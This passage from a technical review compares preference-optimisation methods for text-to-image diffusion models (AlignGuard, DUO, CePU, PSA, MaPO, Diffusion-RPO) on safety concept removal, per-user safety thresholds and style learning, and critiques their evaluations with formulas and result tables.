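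The test of β raises a similar doubt. The supplement to the published version, *AlignGuard* (2025), compares three values and recommends the default of 5,000. But in that test the default gave 0.16 on CoProV2, 0.16 on I2P and 0.23 on Unsafe Diffusion, compared with 0.07, 0.11 and 0.16 in the main results. The supplement doesn't explain the difference. The test may have used a single LoRA without merging, since the paper also reports an average of 0.16 for that version.

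If the higher figures were correct for the full method, AlignGuard would still beat all three rivals on its own test set, CoProV2. However, its lead over SLD on I2P would shrink to 0.03, and ESD-u would be slightly ahead on Unsafe Diffusion. The claim that AlignGuard is safer on CoProV2 is therefore fairly secure, but whether it generalises best to human-written prompts depends on which figures are correct.

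Other errors are minor. The text gives AlignGuard's I2P result as 0.08, which is the figure for SDXL, while the table gives 0.11 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The text also swaps the CoProV2 results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL.

### What the detectors count

Two automatic classifiers label images as safe or unsafe. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Q16 flags images that are inappropriate more broadly. Detecting hate, harassment and illegal activity depends mostly on Q16, because nudity is rarely the problem in these categories. They are also hard to judge from an image alone, since much of the harm depends on who the people are and what they intend.

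Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) replaced Q16 with a newer classifier in *SPQR*, their benchmark of safety methods, because of evidence that Q16 was unreliable. They compared their pair of detectors with the majority vote of three people on 250 images. The detectors wrongly flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. Small differences between low scores are therefore unreliable even with better detectors.

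AlignGuard's scores are already close to the limit of what Q16 and NudeNet can measure. Liu and colleagues report an inappropriate probability of 0.07 for AlignGuard on unsafe prompts, nearly the same as the 0.06 for harmless COCO captions. This is a good result, but the detectors can't distinguish harmful images from false alarms among those still flagged. A low score can also come from a broken model. When applied to all 723 concepts, UCE scored 0.02 on CoProV2 because it could no longer generate much of anything.

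In a small study in the published supplement, 23 volunteers rated images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 35 unsafe and 35 harmless prompts. They rated AlignGuard's images as much safer than those of the rival methods, and as slightly better than the original model's at following harmless prompts. This broadly supports the detector results, but 35 unsafe prompts would give only five per category if spread evenly, too few to tell whether all seven categories improved.

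The scores also cover only the chosen categories. The benchmark *T2ISafety* (2025) covers toxic content, fairness and privacy, including images of identity documents and public figures. AlignGuard has no category for fairness or privacy, so a low inappropriate probability does not show that a model is fair or protects privacy.

### Lost detail and later fine-tuning

FID and CLIP scores may miss some of the damage that safety training does. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested safety methods with TIFA, which breaks each prompt into questions such as how many objects there are or what colour they are. One recent method, DES, improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and lost only one point of CLIP score, but its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6 overall and by 13 points on prompts about food. SLD's overall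 TIFA score dropped to 73.9.

Yousaf and colleagues list AlignGuard among the methods whose developers measured quality only with FID and CLIP. They attribute the lost detail to safety training pushing the representations of different prompts closer together in the text encoder. This may not apply to AlignGuard, whose LoRAs act on the image side of the model. But methods that don't change the text encoder, including SLD, also lost some detail, so a small change in FID is weak evidence that AlignGuard still gets counts and colours right.

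AlignGuard is intended for models with public weights, where users can switch off an external filter. Liu and colleagues recommend adding the merged LoRA permanently to the model's weights before release, so that nobody can remove it without retraining. Added this way, the LoRA also doesn't slow image generation.

However, users of open models routinely retrain them, and this can weaken safety even when it isn't malicious. Alam and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless images, as a company might do to add a new style. Many began to produce unsafe images again, while their image quality stayed the same or improved. After full fine-tuning on ordinary captioned photographs, UCE kept its safety much better than ESD, and ESD did considerably worse when the captions were in languages other than English. Most methods kept more of their safety when the fine-tuning used LoRA instead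 of changing all the weights. The benchmark did not include AlignGuard, so it is unknown how much of its safety would survive such fine-tuning.

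## Removing single concepts and setting safety per user: DUO, CePU and PSA

AlignGuard suppresses hundreds of concepts at once and applies the same safety standard to every user. Three other methods adapt the Diffusion-DPO loss for different purposes. DUO (Direct Unlearning Optimization) and CePU (Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning) remove one concept at a time, such as nudity or a particular actor's face. PSA (Personalized Safety Alignment) covers seven categories of harm but adjusts the safety threshold for each user.

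### DUO: one scene in a safe and an unsafe version

Most earlier methods for removing a concept work through the prompt, for example by training the model to respond to "naked" as if the word were absent. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) argues that users can easily get round this, because there are many synonyms and indirect expressions for nudity and the network keeps the visual features it needs to draw it. DUO trains on images instead. It also leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, so that the removal depends as little as possible on the wording of the prompt.

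An unsafe image alone makes a poor training example because most of what it shows is harmless. Training a model against a picture of a naked woman in a forest also damages its ability to draw women and forests. Adding a safe image of the same scene, such as a clothed woman in the same forest, solves this, as with AlignGuard's matched pairs.

AlignGuard generates the two images from separate prompts, so the pose and background may differ as well. DUO uses SDEdit, an image-editing technique, to keep the scene the same:

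1. Generate an unsafe image from the prompt "naked".
2. Add noise to it, up to three-quarters of the way through the noise schedule.
3. Remove the noise again with the prompt "dressed", while steering away from "naked".

The noise leaves enough of the original image to preserve its rough layout. Park and colleagues made 256 pairs for nudity and used the detector NudeNet to find failures, which they regenerated. Violence was harder to remove because it takes many forms. They split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained a LoRA on 64 pairs for each, and merged the four LoRAs, much as AlignGuard merges its experts.

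In early experiments, the KL penalty built into DPO did not protect unrelated abilities well enough. DUO therefore adds a second penalty:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \lVert \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_T$ is pure noise, so the penalty keeps the trained model's first denoising step close to the reference model's. It doesn't apply at lower noise levels, where the input contains traces of the unsafe image and the penalty would preserve the content that DUO is meant to remove. At a low β, ordinary pictures became unrecognisable without the penalty but remained plausible with it.

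### What DUO achieved

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts designed to defeat safety training. DUO's defence success rate for nudity (the share of images in which NudeNet found no exposed body parts) was close to 90% against every attack in the main experiments, including one that used access to the model's weights. Success rates for violence were generally lower, which Park and colleagues attribute to violence being a more abstract concept.

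Removing nudity changed ordinary images little. With β at 250, FID on COCO captions rose from 13.52 to 13.59 and the CLIP score fell from 30.95 to 30.84. The paper gives a CLIP score of 19.88 for β at 500, which is almost certainly a misprint, because a higher β should keep the model closer to the original. The choice of β mattered more when removing violence, where FID was 13.37 with β at 1,000 but 18.28 with β at 500.

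DUO needs little data. Results improved as the number of pairs increased to 64 and then hardly changed, even with 1,024. Four training runs with different random seeds gave similar results, and AlignGuard's evaluation doesn't include this check. DUO also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, where FID improved slightly.

The defence success rate has two weaknesses. NudeNet both selected the training pairs and scored the results, so any kind of nudity it misses could survive unnoticed. The rate also doesn't require a usable picture, and when attackers had access to the weights, DUO often blocked them by producing completely corrupted images. Park and colleagues also warn that removing a concept may affect harmless things that look very similar. After removing violence, they tested the model on ketchup and strawberry jam, and report that it could still draw both.

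### Why few-step models need a different loss

Many image generators are now distilled, meaning that a second training stage teaches them to produce in two to eight steps what the original model produces in 50 to 100. A developer could remove a concept from the original model, but would have to repeat the distillation. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead remove the concept directly from the distilled model. They found that losses based on noise-prediction error, including those of DUO and AlignGuard, are poorly suited to this.

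In an ordinary diffusion model, the predicted noise determines a prediction of the final image:

$$\hat{x}_\theta(x_t) = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Substituting the formula for $x_t$ shows that the error in this image is a fixed multiple of the noise-prediction error:

$$\lVert x_0 - \hat{x}_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2$$

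Where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, for example, the image error is three times the noise error, so training that lowers one lowers the other. Some distilled models, known as latent consistency models, calculate the final image differently:

$$f_\theta(x_t) = c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,x_t + c_{\text{out}}(t)\,\hat{x}_\theta(x_t)$$

They mix some of the noisy input back into the prediction, in proportions that depend on the step, so even a perfect noise prediction can leave an error in the image. The error in the noise prediction and the error in the image stay proportional only if $c_{\text{skip}}$ is 0 and $c_{\text{out}}$ is 1.

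This can't be the whole explanation, because the concept was still hard to remove when Patel and colleagues used the image error itself, which avoids the problem. They argue that few-step generation depends on consistency, meaning that the model predicts the same final image from different points on a denoising path. The image error at a single step does nothing to preserve this consistency.

### The consistency error

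CePU takes a training image and adds the same noise to it at two nearby levels, 20 steps apart on a scale of 1,000. The model predicts the final image from each, and the difference between the predictions is

$$\delta_\theta(x_{t_j}) = f_\theta(x_{t_j}) - f_\theta(x_{t_{j-1}})$$

The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO, with squared consistency errors in place of noise-prediction errors:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta(x^w) - \Delta(x^l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(x) = \lVert\delta_\theta(x_{t_j})\rVert^2 - \lVert\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t_j})\rVert^2$$

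Training therefore makes the predictions agree more closely on the safe image and less closely on the unsafe one, both under the unsafe prompt.

The link to DPO comes from adding up the differences along a whole path. With no noise, the model's prediction is the image itself, so the differences sum to the total error, $f_\theta(x_t) - x_0$. Squaring this sum gives

$$\lVert f_\theta(x_t) - x_0\rVert^2 = \sum_j \lVert\delta_j\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{j<k}\delta_j\cdot\delta_k$$

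If the final image follows a Gaussian distribution around the prediction, DPO's exact reward compares the left-hand side for the trained model and the reference model. CePU keeps the first sum on the right and drops the second. The second sum multiplies differences from separate steps, so computing it would require running the model along the whole path for every update.

Dropping this part can reverse the reward. For example, if an image is a single number and the path has two steps, the trained model's differences could be 1 and −1, which cancel to give a total error of 0. The reference model's could be 0 and 1, which give a total error of 1. The trained model is better, but its squared differences add up to 2 and the reference model's to 1, so CePU treats it as worse. Patel and colleagues give this example and call their reward a heuristic. Its sign is correct whenever the dropped part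 is smaller than the part they keep. They rely on their experiments to show that the method works in practice.

A retention term protects other content. It uses the safe image with the safe prompt $c^S$ and keeps the trained model's prediction close to the reference model's:

$$L_{\text{ret}} = \lVert f_\theta(x^w_{t_j}, c^S) - f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t_{j-1}}, c^S)\rVert^2$$

A weight λ controls its strength. Patel and colleagues set λ to 10 for nudity and 100 for identities.

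### Nudity and identity removal

Patel and colleagues trained every preference method on the same SDEdit pairs, so their comparison tests AlignGuard's loss without its large dataset. They generated all images in four steps. The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet found across six sets of test prompts. It also gives LPIPS, which here measures how much training changed the look of harmless images. An LPIPS of 0 means no change.

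| Method | Detections, DreamShaper-V8-LCM | LPIPS, DreamShaper-V8-LCM | Detections, SD-Turbo | LPIPS, SD-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 3,120 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
| DUO, β = 100 | 301 | 0.054 | 98 | 0.084 |
| AlignGuard, β = 100 | 217 | 0.101 | 16 | 0.137 |
| CePU, β = 500 | 130 | 0.083 | 6 | 0.079 |
| CePU, β = 1,000 | 225 | 0.035 | 66 | 0.040 |

DUO and AlignGuard still removed about 89% of detections or more, so losses based on noise-prediction error can work on few-step models, but they balance safety against changes to other images less well than CePU does. The paper's main comparison sets CePU's β to 500, which on DreamShaper makes it safer than DUO but changes harmless images more. With β at 1,000, CePU beats DUO on both measures and nearly matches AlignGuard's safety with about a third of the change. The same β has different effects in different losses, so comparing methods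 across a range of settings is fairer than comparing them at one value. CLIP scores barely moved for any of the three methods.

CePU also works on SD-Turbo, which was distilled without enforcing consistency. Patel and colleagues suggest that their loss captures something common to all few-step models. The result also leaves some doubt about whether consistency is the reason CePU works.

For identities, they removed either Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt and measured how often a face detector still recognised the target. They also tested four other actors, whom the model should still be able to draw. These are the results on DreamShaper-V8-LCM:

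| Method | Jolie recognised | Other actors recognised | Pitt recognised | Other actors recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 61% | 68% | 58% | 68% |
| DUO | 0% | 26% | 0% | 28% |
| AlignGuard | 0% | 33% | 2% | 47% |
| CePU | 0% | 55% | 0% | 59% |

CePU preserves the other actors much better than AlignGuard when the target has to disappear completely, but its lead is smaller if partial removal is acceptable. With a higher β, AlignGuard left Jolie recognisable in 20% of images and the other actors in 61%. This raised its combined score for removal and retention from 49 to 69, close to CePU's 71. For Pitt, AlignGuard's best score at any setting was 64, compared with 74 for CePU.

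Even CePU reduced the model's ability to draw other actors. Its retention term used only generic prompts such as "a woman", so nothing in the training specifically protected other faces. Removal was less complete on an older version of DreamShaper, where the detector still recognised Jolie in 19% of CePU's images. Each target had only 64 test images, so one image changes the result by 1.6 percentage points.

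Objects have no obvious safe counterpart, so Patel and colleagues left out the chosen image for them and trained only against the target. After they removed German Shepherds, a classifier recognised none in the new images. Its accuracy stayed at about 35% on the similar-looking Malinois and fell from 62% to 58% on the Norwegian Elkhound.

### Fifteen minutes or a day

CePU takes about 15 minutes on one A5000 processor. Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DUO and then distilling the model took another 24 hours on four of these processors. On I2P prompts, CePU left 19 nudity detections and the longer process left 20, compared with 290 for a distilled model without removal. CePU is faster because it skips the distillation, not because of its new loss, since the other preference methods also needed no more than 15 minutes on the distilled models.

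Patel and colleagues did not test removing violence, which had been harder for DUO, or removing several concepts at once. They used only automatic measures.

### PSA: a threshold for each user

With DUO and CePU, the developer decides what to remove, whereas in PSA the decision depends on a profile of the user. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, simulated 1,000 users by sampling attributes such as age, gender, religion and health. The language model GPT-4.1-mini inferred which of seven categories each user would ban or allow: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking images and propaganda. The most permissive of five test profiles describes a 35-year-old man with a hearing impairment who bans only non-consensual content. The strictest describes a five-year-old girl with an intellectual disability, for whom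 all seven categories are banned.

A short description of each profile goes through another language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaging that model's final internal representations gives a list of 4,096 numbers, which takes up 16 kilobytes. An adapter feeds this list, $e_u$, into the image model through a second cross-attention branch beside the one for the prompt, $e_t$:

$$Z' = \mathrm{Attn}(ZW_q,\, e_tW_k,\, e_tW_v) + \mathrm{Attn}(ZW_q,\, e_uW'_k,\, e_uW'_v)$$

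$Z$ holds the image features, and training changes only the new matrices $W'_k$ and $W'_v$. Attention normally weighs several items against each other, such as the words of a prompt. If the profile enters as a single vector, there is nothing to weigh it against, so the branch makes the same adjustment at every position in the image. The rest of the network then has to use this uniform adjustment to remove a particular object. The adapter slows generation by about 6%.

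For the training data, called Sage, Lei and colleagues wrote matched unsafe and safe prompts and generated the images with FLUX.1-dev, a version of FLUX.1. The same two images can then form different preference pairs:

| Prompt | User's attitude to the category | Chosen image | Rejected image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Any | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Banned | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Allowed | Unsafe | Safe |

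The first two rows match the two terms in AlignGuard's loss. The third row is new and trains the model to give permissive users what they asked for. PSA then applies the Diffusion-DPO loss, with the profile as an extra input to the model.

### How much the profile changes

Lei and colleagues compared the test profiles with an AlignGuard model that they had retrained on Sage. The figures are inappropriate probabilities.

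| Model | SD 1.5, Sage | SD 1.5, CoProV2 | SDXL, Sage | SDXL, CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.505 | 0.432 | 0.580 | 0.482 |
| AlignGuard, retrained | 0.430 | 0.363 | 0.465 | 0.448 |
| PSA, most permissive profile | 0.256 | 0.197 | 0.390 | 0.285 |
| PSA, strictest profile | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.096 | 0.105 |

The user's profile makes a large difference on SDXL but little on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where about four-fifths of PSA's reduction on Sage already occurs with the most permissive profile. On the older model, PSA therefore acts mostly as ordinary safety training, affecting even users who allow the content.

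The table doesn't show that PSA is safer than the best version of AlignGuard. Liu and colleagues reported 0.07 for AlignGuard on CoProV2 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, well below the 0.363 for the retrained version and also below PSA's strictest result.

Image quality also varied with the safety profile. On SDXL, the Aesthetics score was 5.90 before training, 6.05 for the most permissive profile and 5.51 for the strictest. Lei and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing over-cautious restrictions, but this can't explain PSA's higher score because the original SDXL had no such safety training to relax. Training on images from FLUX.1-dev, a stronger model, may have contributed.

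The pass rate is a more direct test. An image passes if it contains nothing the user bans and clearly shows any allowed content the prompt requested. On SDXL, PSA's pass rate was 68.4%, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt to suit the user before AlignGuard generated the image. Rewriting tended to remove content even for users who allowed it. When the user's profile was added to the prompt instead, the person in the picture began to resemble the user. For users not in the training data, the pass rates were 65.2% for PSA and 54.4% for rewriting.

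On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version of PSA that received only the lists of banned and allowed categories passed 51.2% of the time, and one that received only the personal attributes passed 38.4%. The version that received both passed 64.3% of the time. The lists matter more, but adding the attributes seems to help.

That last gain may be partly circular, because GPT-4.1-mini both inferred the users' preferences from their attributes and judged the images using the users' profiles. If it associates religious users with disliking certain images, PSA can learn that association and score higher for reproducing it. Three human experts agreed with the judge's pass or fail decisions in 84% of 120 cases, but they were also checking images against the simulated profiles. The study did not collect preferences from real people with these attributes.

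### Whose standard a model should follow

Lei and colleagues argue that safety thresholds should be set per user because a single standard is too strict for some people and too lax for others. For example, a medical teacher needs accurate anatomical images that a general filter may treat as explicit, while a parent may want to block images that most adults would accept.

The case for a minimum safety level for all users is strongest where the harm falls on someone other than the user. A person's willingness to look at child sexual abuse material is no reason to generate it. The same applies to a fake nude image of a real person, which harms that person no matter who requests it. Malicious users could also claim whatever profile gives them the most freedom. Lei and colleagues accept this and propose a fixed minimum, with personal settings only above it. They also recommend that users choose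 their own settings, because inferring them from age or religion risks stereotyping.

PSA excludes illegal activity, intellectual property infringement and political content from its personal settings. It treats hate and harassment as matters of individual sensitivity, although the people these images target are often not the people who generate them. Individual sensitivity is a better basis for filtering shocking images, which mainly affect the people who see them.

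The experiments show that one model can follow different users' safety profiles, though it still fails in about a third of cases on SDXL. Strict profiles are also less reliable on unfamiliar concepts. With the strictest profile, a model judge found unsafe content in 12.4% of images for concepts in the training data and 35.2% of images for 21 new concepts. The experiments don't test whether real users would be better served by individual profiles than by one well-chosen standard.

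The study also doesn't test whether a fixed minimum level of safety would hold. PSA leaves the original image model frozen, so anyone with the weights can switch off the adapter and recover the unsafe model. Park and colleagues, like AlignGuard's developers, recommend changing the weights before release. DUO could therefore provide the minimum, and an adapter like PSA's could add stricter settings for individual users. None of the three studies tested this combination.

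## Learning a visual style: Pick-Style, Pick-Cartoon and Diffusion-RPO

Preference pairs can add a visual style to a model's images, just as safety training uses them to remove content. In each pair, the chosen image has the style, the rejected image is realistic, and the prompt describes only the scene. Both images fit the prompt, so the consistent difference between them is the style. A model that learns this difference from cartoon pairs will draw a cartoon harbour when a user types "a harbour at dusk".

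### Pick-Style

In the 2024 experiment, Hong and colleagues trained SDXL on 1,000 cartoon pairs and, separately, on 1,000 pixel-art pairs. They then generated images for 100 new scene descriptions and asked GPT-4o to choose between MaPO's image and one from another method. GPT-4o chose MaPO's image in more than 73% of the cartoon comparisons with Diffusion-DPO and supervised fine-tuning, and in almost all of the pixel-art ones.

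The third baseline was SDXL with no extra training and the style named at the start of the prompt. MaPO won 66% of these comparisons for one style and 83% for the other. With 100 prompts, the standard error is four or five percentage points, so chance doesn't explain either result.

The win over prompting is surprising because SDXL had made the chosen images from this kind of prompt, so a model that reproduced its training data perfectly would only match prompting. Hong and colleagues attribute the win to MaPO learning and strengthening hidden features of the style, and they point to the smoother shading on a picture of Darth Vader's helmet.

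The judge's instructions may explain part of the win. GPT-4o had to pick the image that followed the prompt better and looked more like a cartoon, and the instructions listed vibrant colours and exaggerated features as signs of a cartoon. Training against realistic images could make a model's pictures more exaggerated than its examples, and such pictures would score well under these instructions. GPT-4o also gave one answer for both criteria, so an image could win on style even if it followed the prompt less accurately.

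It is unclear which prompts produced the rejected images. According to the paper, the prompts began with a request for a realistic, high-resolution picture. But Hong and colleagues wrote in their published description of the cartoon set that SDXL made the images from the plain scene description. If the paper is right, the contrast within each pair was sharper than it would have been with the model's ordinary output.

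### Lower β for Diffusion-DPO

The main comparison used a β of 2,500 for Diffusion-DPO, but lower values, down to 50, also failed to produce a cartoon from a portrait prompt full of photographic terms. For a prompt about an astronaut in a jungle, these lower values slightly simplified the image's lines and details.

Hong and colleagues judged these trials by eye and published images for only two prompts, without win rates. They also concede that the size or quality of the training set may partly explain the results. The learning rate and the number of updates also limit how far a model moves, but Hong and colleagues report no trials varying either for Diffusion-DPO. In the 2026 version, they add that lowering β often harms image quality because it also weakens the part of the objective that makes good outputs likely, though their evidence for this comes from language models.

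### Pick-Cartoon

In the 2026 experiments, MaPO outscored Diffusion-DPO by the widest margin on Pick-Cartoon, where it also scored higher than supervised fine-tuning. Trained on 5,000 pairs, five times as many as in Pick-Style, MaPO turned a landscape into a cartoon, while Diffusion-DPO still failed to apply the style properly.

The test prompts came from the Human Preference Dataset, and some already specify a style, such as the safety experiment's prompt for an oil painting in the manner of Samokhvalov. A cartoon generated from that prompt would still get full credit for cartoon style. The scores therefore measure how strongly each method imposes the style, but not whether the model still follows the rest of the prompt.

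### Diffusion-RPO: comparisons across prompts

*Diffusion-RPO* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts relative preference optimisation from language models. It keeps the reference model but changes which images the loss compares. Diffusion-DPO compares a chosen image only with the rejected image for the same prompt, while Diffusion-RPO compares it with every rejected image in the training batch. A batch of 8 pairs therefore gives 64 comparisons instead of 8.

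For chosen image $i$ and rejected image $j$, the loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss times a weight:

$$L_{ij} = -\,\omega_{ij}\,\log\sigma\Big(-B\big[(e^w_{\theta,i}-e^w_{\mathrm{ref},i})-(e^l_{\theta,j}-e^l_{\mathrm{ref},j})\big]\Big)$$

The weight depends on how similar the two examples are. CLIP turns each image and its prompt into a joint list of numbers, and $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between the two lists. Then

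$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}$$

so the weights for each chosen image add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how quickly they fall with distance. Suppose a chosen image lies at distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 from three rejected images. With τ at 0.01, the nearest one receives practically all the weight. With τ at 0.5 the weights are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, and with τ at 5 they are almost equal.

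In Gu and colleagues' trials on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best temperature depended on the task. For general preference, where the details of the prompt matter, the lowest temperature gave the best HPS and ImageReward scores. For Van Gogh's style, FID (lower is better) fell as the temperature rose, from 31.96 with τ at 0.01 to 16.26 at 0.1 and 13.25 at 5. Every chosen image has the style and every rejected image lacks it, so even a comparison between a painted street and an unrelated photograph of a cat contains information about the style.

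This explanation is incomplete, because the extra comparisons reuse the same images. The gradient is still a sum of terms that pull the model towards the chosen images and push it away from the rejected ones, and only the strength of each term changes. At the first update, when the trained model equals the reference, equal weights give exactly the Diffusion-DPO gradient. Any benefit must come later, from how the loss changes the strength of these terms once the model has separated some images better than others.

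### Van Gogh, sketch and winter

Gu and colleagues designed their style task partly as a cheaper and more reproducible way to test preference methods than human ratings. They built 10,000 pairs for each of three styles: Van Gogh, pencil sketch and winter. For each pair, they took an image from Pick-a-Pic as the rejected image and restyled it with an image-editing model to make the chosen one. The two images therefore share a composition, unlike those in Pick-Style, which SDXL generated separately.

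The table shows the FID between the chosen training images and images the trained models generated from the same prompts. In the last three rows, training used supervised fine-tuning first and then the second method.

| Method | SD 1.5, Van Gogh | SD 1.5, sketch | SD 1.5, winter | SDXL, Van Gogh | SDXL, sketch | SDXL, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.34 | 20.56 | 16.31 | 28.15 | 16.41 | 21.74 |
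| Diffusion-DPO | 91.80 | 34.67 | 63.43 | 152.35 | 137.07 | 99.37 |
| Diffusion-RPO | 42.24 | 29.36 | 33.29 | 97.57 | 59.75 | 85.54 |
| Supervised, then supervised | 14.73 | 19.89 | 16.06 | 22.71 | 30.48 | 30.78 |
| Supervised, then Diffusion-DPO | 47.47 | 24.92 | 26.26 | 25.62 | 23.32 | 20.02 |
| Supervised, then Diffusion-RPO | 13.25 | 17.54 | 14.50 | 17.95 | 15.96 | 15.75 |

Among methods trained in a single stage, supervised fine-tuning was the best by a wide margin in every column. Diffusion-RPO had the best result in every column only when it followed supervised fine-tuning, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it then lowered FID by just two or three points. The abstract's claim that Diffusion-RPO outperforms supervised fine-tuning at style alignment is therefore true only of the two-stage version.

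Unequal learning rates may exaggerate the gap in the single-stage results. The published settings use a rate of $10^{-7}$ for supervised fine-tuning of SDXL, while the formula for first-stage preference training gives about $8 \times 10^{-9}$, a twelfth of that. The optimisers rescale gradients, so the learning rate largely determines how far each update moves the model. Gu and colleagues do not report FID for the original models, so it is unclear whether Diffusion-DPO barely changed them or moved them in the wrong direction.

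FID also favours supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the images that FID uses as its target. A model can improve its score by copying the editing models' artefacts, and because the test reuses the training prompts, it can't distinguish a learned style from memorised pictures. In the example images, supervised fine-tuning captured details but was weaker on backgrounds. Diffusion-DPO after supervised fine-tuning added too much green to the Van Gogh pictures and covered the subjects of winter scenes with snowflakes.

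### How well Diffusion-DPO learns a style

Both studies found that Diffusion-DPO learns a style poorly when it starts from the original model, and that supervised fine-tuning does better. Hong and colleagues found this on the cartoon pairs in 2024, and Gu and colleagues found it for all three of their styles. The agreement is fairly convincing because the studies used different styles, measures and ways of making pairs. However, both mainly used high values of β (2,500 and 5,000).

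The two teams disagree about how well supervised fine-tuning works. Hong and colleagues say that it failed to learn either style from 1,000 examples. Gu and colleagues had ten times as many examples. On SDXL, they also used eight times as many images per update, with the same learning rate and number of updates (2,000). The amount of data is the most likely reason for the difference, which would make MaPO most useful when examples are scarce.

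The studies also differ on the remedy. Hong and colleagues remove the reference model, while Gu and colleagues train on the chosen images first, as the developers of DPO recommend when the data look unlike the model's output. Even after this first stage, Diffusion-DPO left FID worse than supervised fine-tuning alone in four of the six cases, including all three on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which suggests that a mismatch with the reference is not the whole problem. Diffusion-SDPO gives another plausible reason, which is that pushing the model away from a rejected image can also damage the chosen one, especially when the two share a composition.

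Removing the reference model isn't always enough either. Gu and colleagues tried two losses that, like MaPO, combine supervised fine-tuning with a preference term and use no reference model. One adapted ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) from language models to diffusion, and the other added comparisons across prompts. On SDXL, both produced the right style for some prompts and failed on others. These preliminary trials did not include MaPO, whose preference term is different. They suggest that MaPO's success depends on its particular loss or data as well as on having no reference model.

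### StyleDrop and style-aligned generation

Specialised style methods need far fewer images. *StyleDrop* (2023) can start from a single picture in the desired style. It adds a small set of weights, called an adapter, to the image generator Muse and trains them for 1,000 steps. Muse predicts an image as a grid of tokens instead of removing noise. A person then picks good pictures from the trained model's output, and a second round trains on up to ten of them. An automatic version selects the pictures by CLIP score. The second round is supervised fine-tuning on the selected pictures, so StyleDrop also learns from preferences, but it does not train on the rejected ones.

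Amir Hertz and colleagues introduced style-aligned generation, which needs no training. The model generates several images together, and its attention layers let each one use features of a shared reference image, so they all share the same style. The user has to supply that reference each time, whereas a trained model stores the style in its weights.

| Approach | What the user supplies | Training |
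|---|---|---|
| Naming the style in the prompt | A phrase | None |
| Style-aligned generation | One reference image | None |
| StyleDrop | One or a few images, then a selection of the results | Adapter, two rounds |
| MaPO on Pick-Style | 1,000 pairs | Full denoising network |
| Diffusion-RPO after supervised fine-tuning | 10,000 pairs | Two stages |

Neither Hong and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues compared their methods with a specialised style method such as StyleDrop. The 2026 MaPO paper compares MaPO with specialised methods only for personalisation, so its style results show only that MaPO beats Diffusion-DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

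A fair comparison would also need styles that are hard to describe in words, because those are the ones for which users most need to train a model. Neither preference study tested one. Cartoon, pixel art, Van Gogh and pencil sketch all have familiar names, and SDXL could already draw cartoons on request. *StyleDrop* includes harder styles, such as a melting golden 3D rendering, and a user study that covers both consistency of style and agreement with the prompt.

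### When the prompt names another style

Hong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a spaceship battle in a thunderstorm, with dramatic lighting and "cinematic composition". SDXL, supervised fine-tuning and Diffusion-DPO produced film-like images. SDXL did so even when its prompt also named Disney animation. Only MaPO produced a cartoon, which Hong and colleagues present as a success.

The conflict in this prompt is mild, because an animated film can also have cinematic composition and dramatic lighting. It is clearer in the portrait prompt from the β trials, which requested a photograph and named several photographers and a Nikon camera. Most people who typed that prompt would want a photograph, but Hong and colleagues count Diffusion-DPO's failure to draw a cartoon as a fault, since they want cartoons "regardless of the stylistic indications in the prompt". By their standard,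 producing a strong style and ignoring the user both count as success, so the results can't separate the two.

The training data don't prepare the model to drop its learned style when a prompt asks for a different one. For Pick-Style, GPT-3.5 Turbo was instructed to remove words such as "animation", "8k" and "oil painting" from the prompts, so the model should rarely have seen a request for another style. But Gu and colleagues take their prompts from Pick-a-Pic, where users often name an artist, and several of their published examples do so. When a prompt names the illustrator Artgerm and the chosen image is in Van Gogh's style, training directly rewards the model for disregarding the prompt.

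The spaceship picture is therefore evidence that a learned style can override the prompt, but a single image doesn't show how often this happens. A better test would use prompts that name no style, prompts that name the cartoon style, and prompts that name another style, such as a photograph or a watercolour. People who had not seen the prompts would identify the style of each image. A model that had changed only its default style would draw cartoons for the first two groups and the requested style for the third, while one that no longer followed style instructions would draw cartoons for all three. Separate questions about objects, counts and colours, like those in TIFA, would show whether the model had also become worse at following other parts of the prompt. The original SDXL should be tested in the same way, since it also misses some requests.

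*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) includes part of such a test. Researchers trained models to prefer real photographs to generated or altered images, then asked people to judge non-photographic pictures. The trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium beat the original in 73.33% of comparisons in each of the two categories tested. So training towards one look need not make other kinds of image worse, though these preferences don't prove that the pictures kept the requested style.

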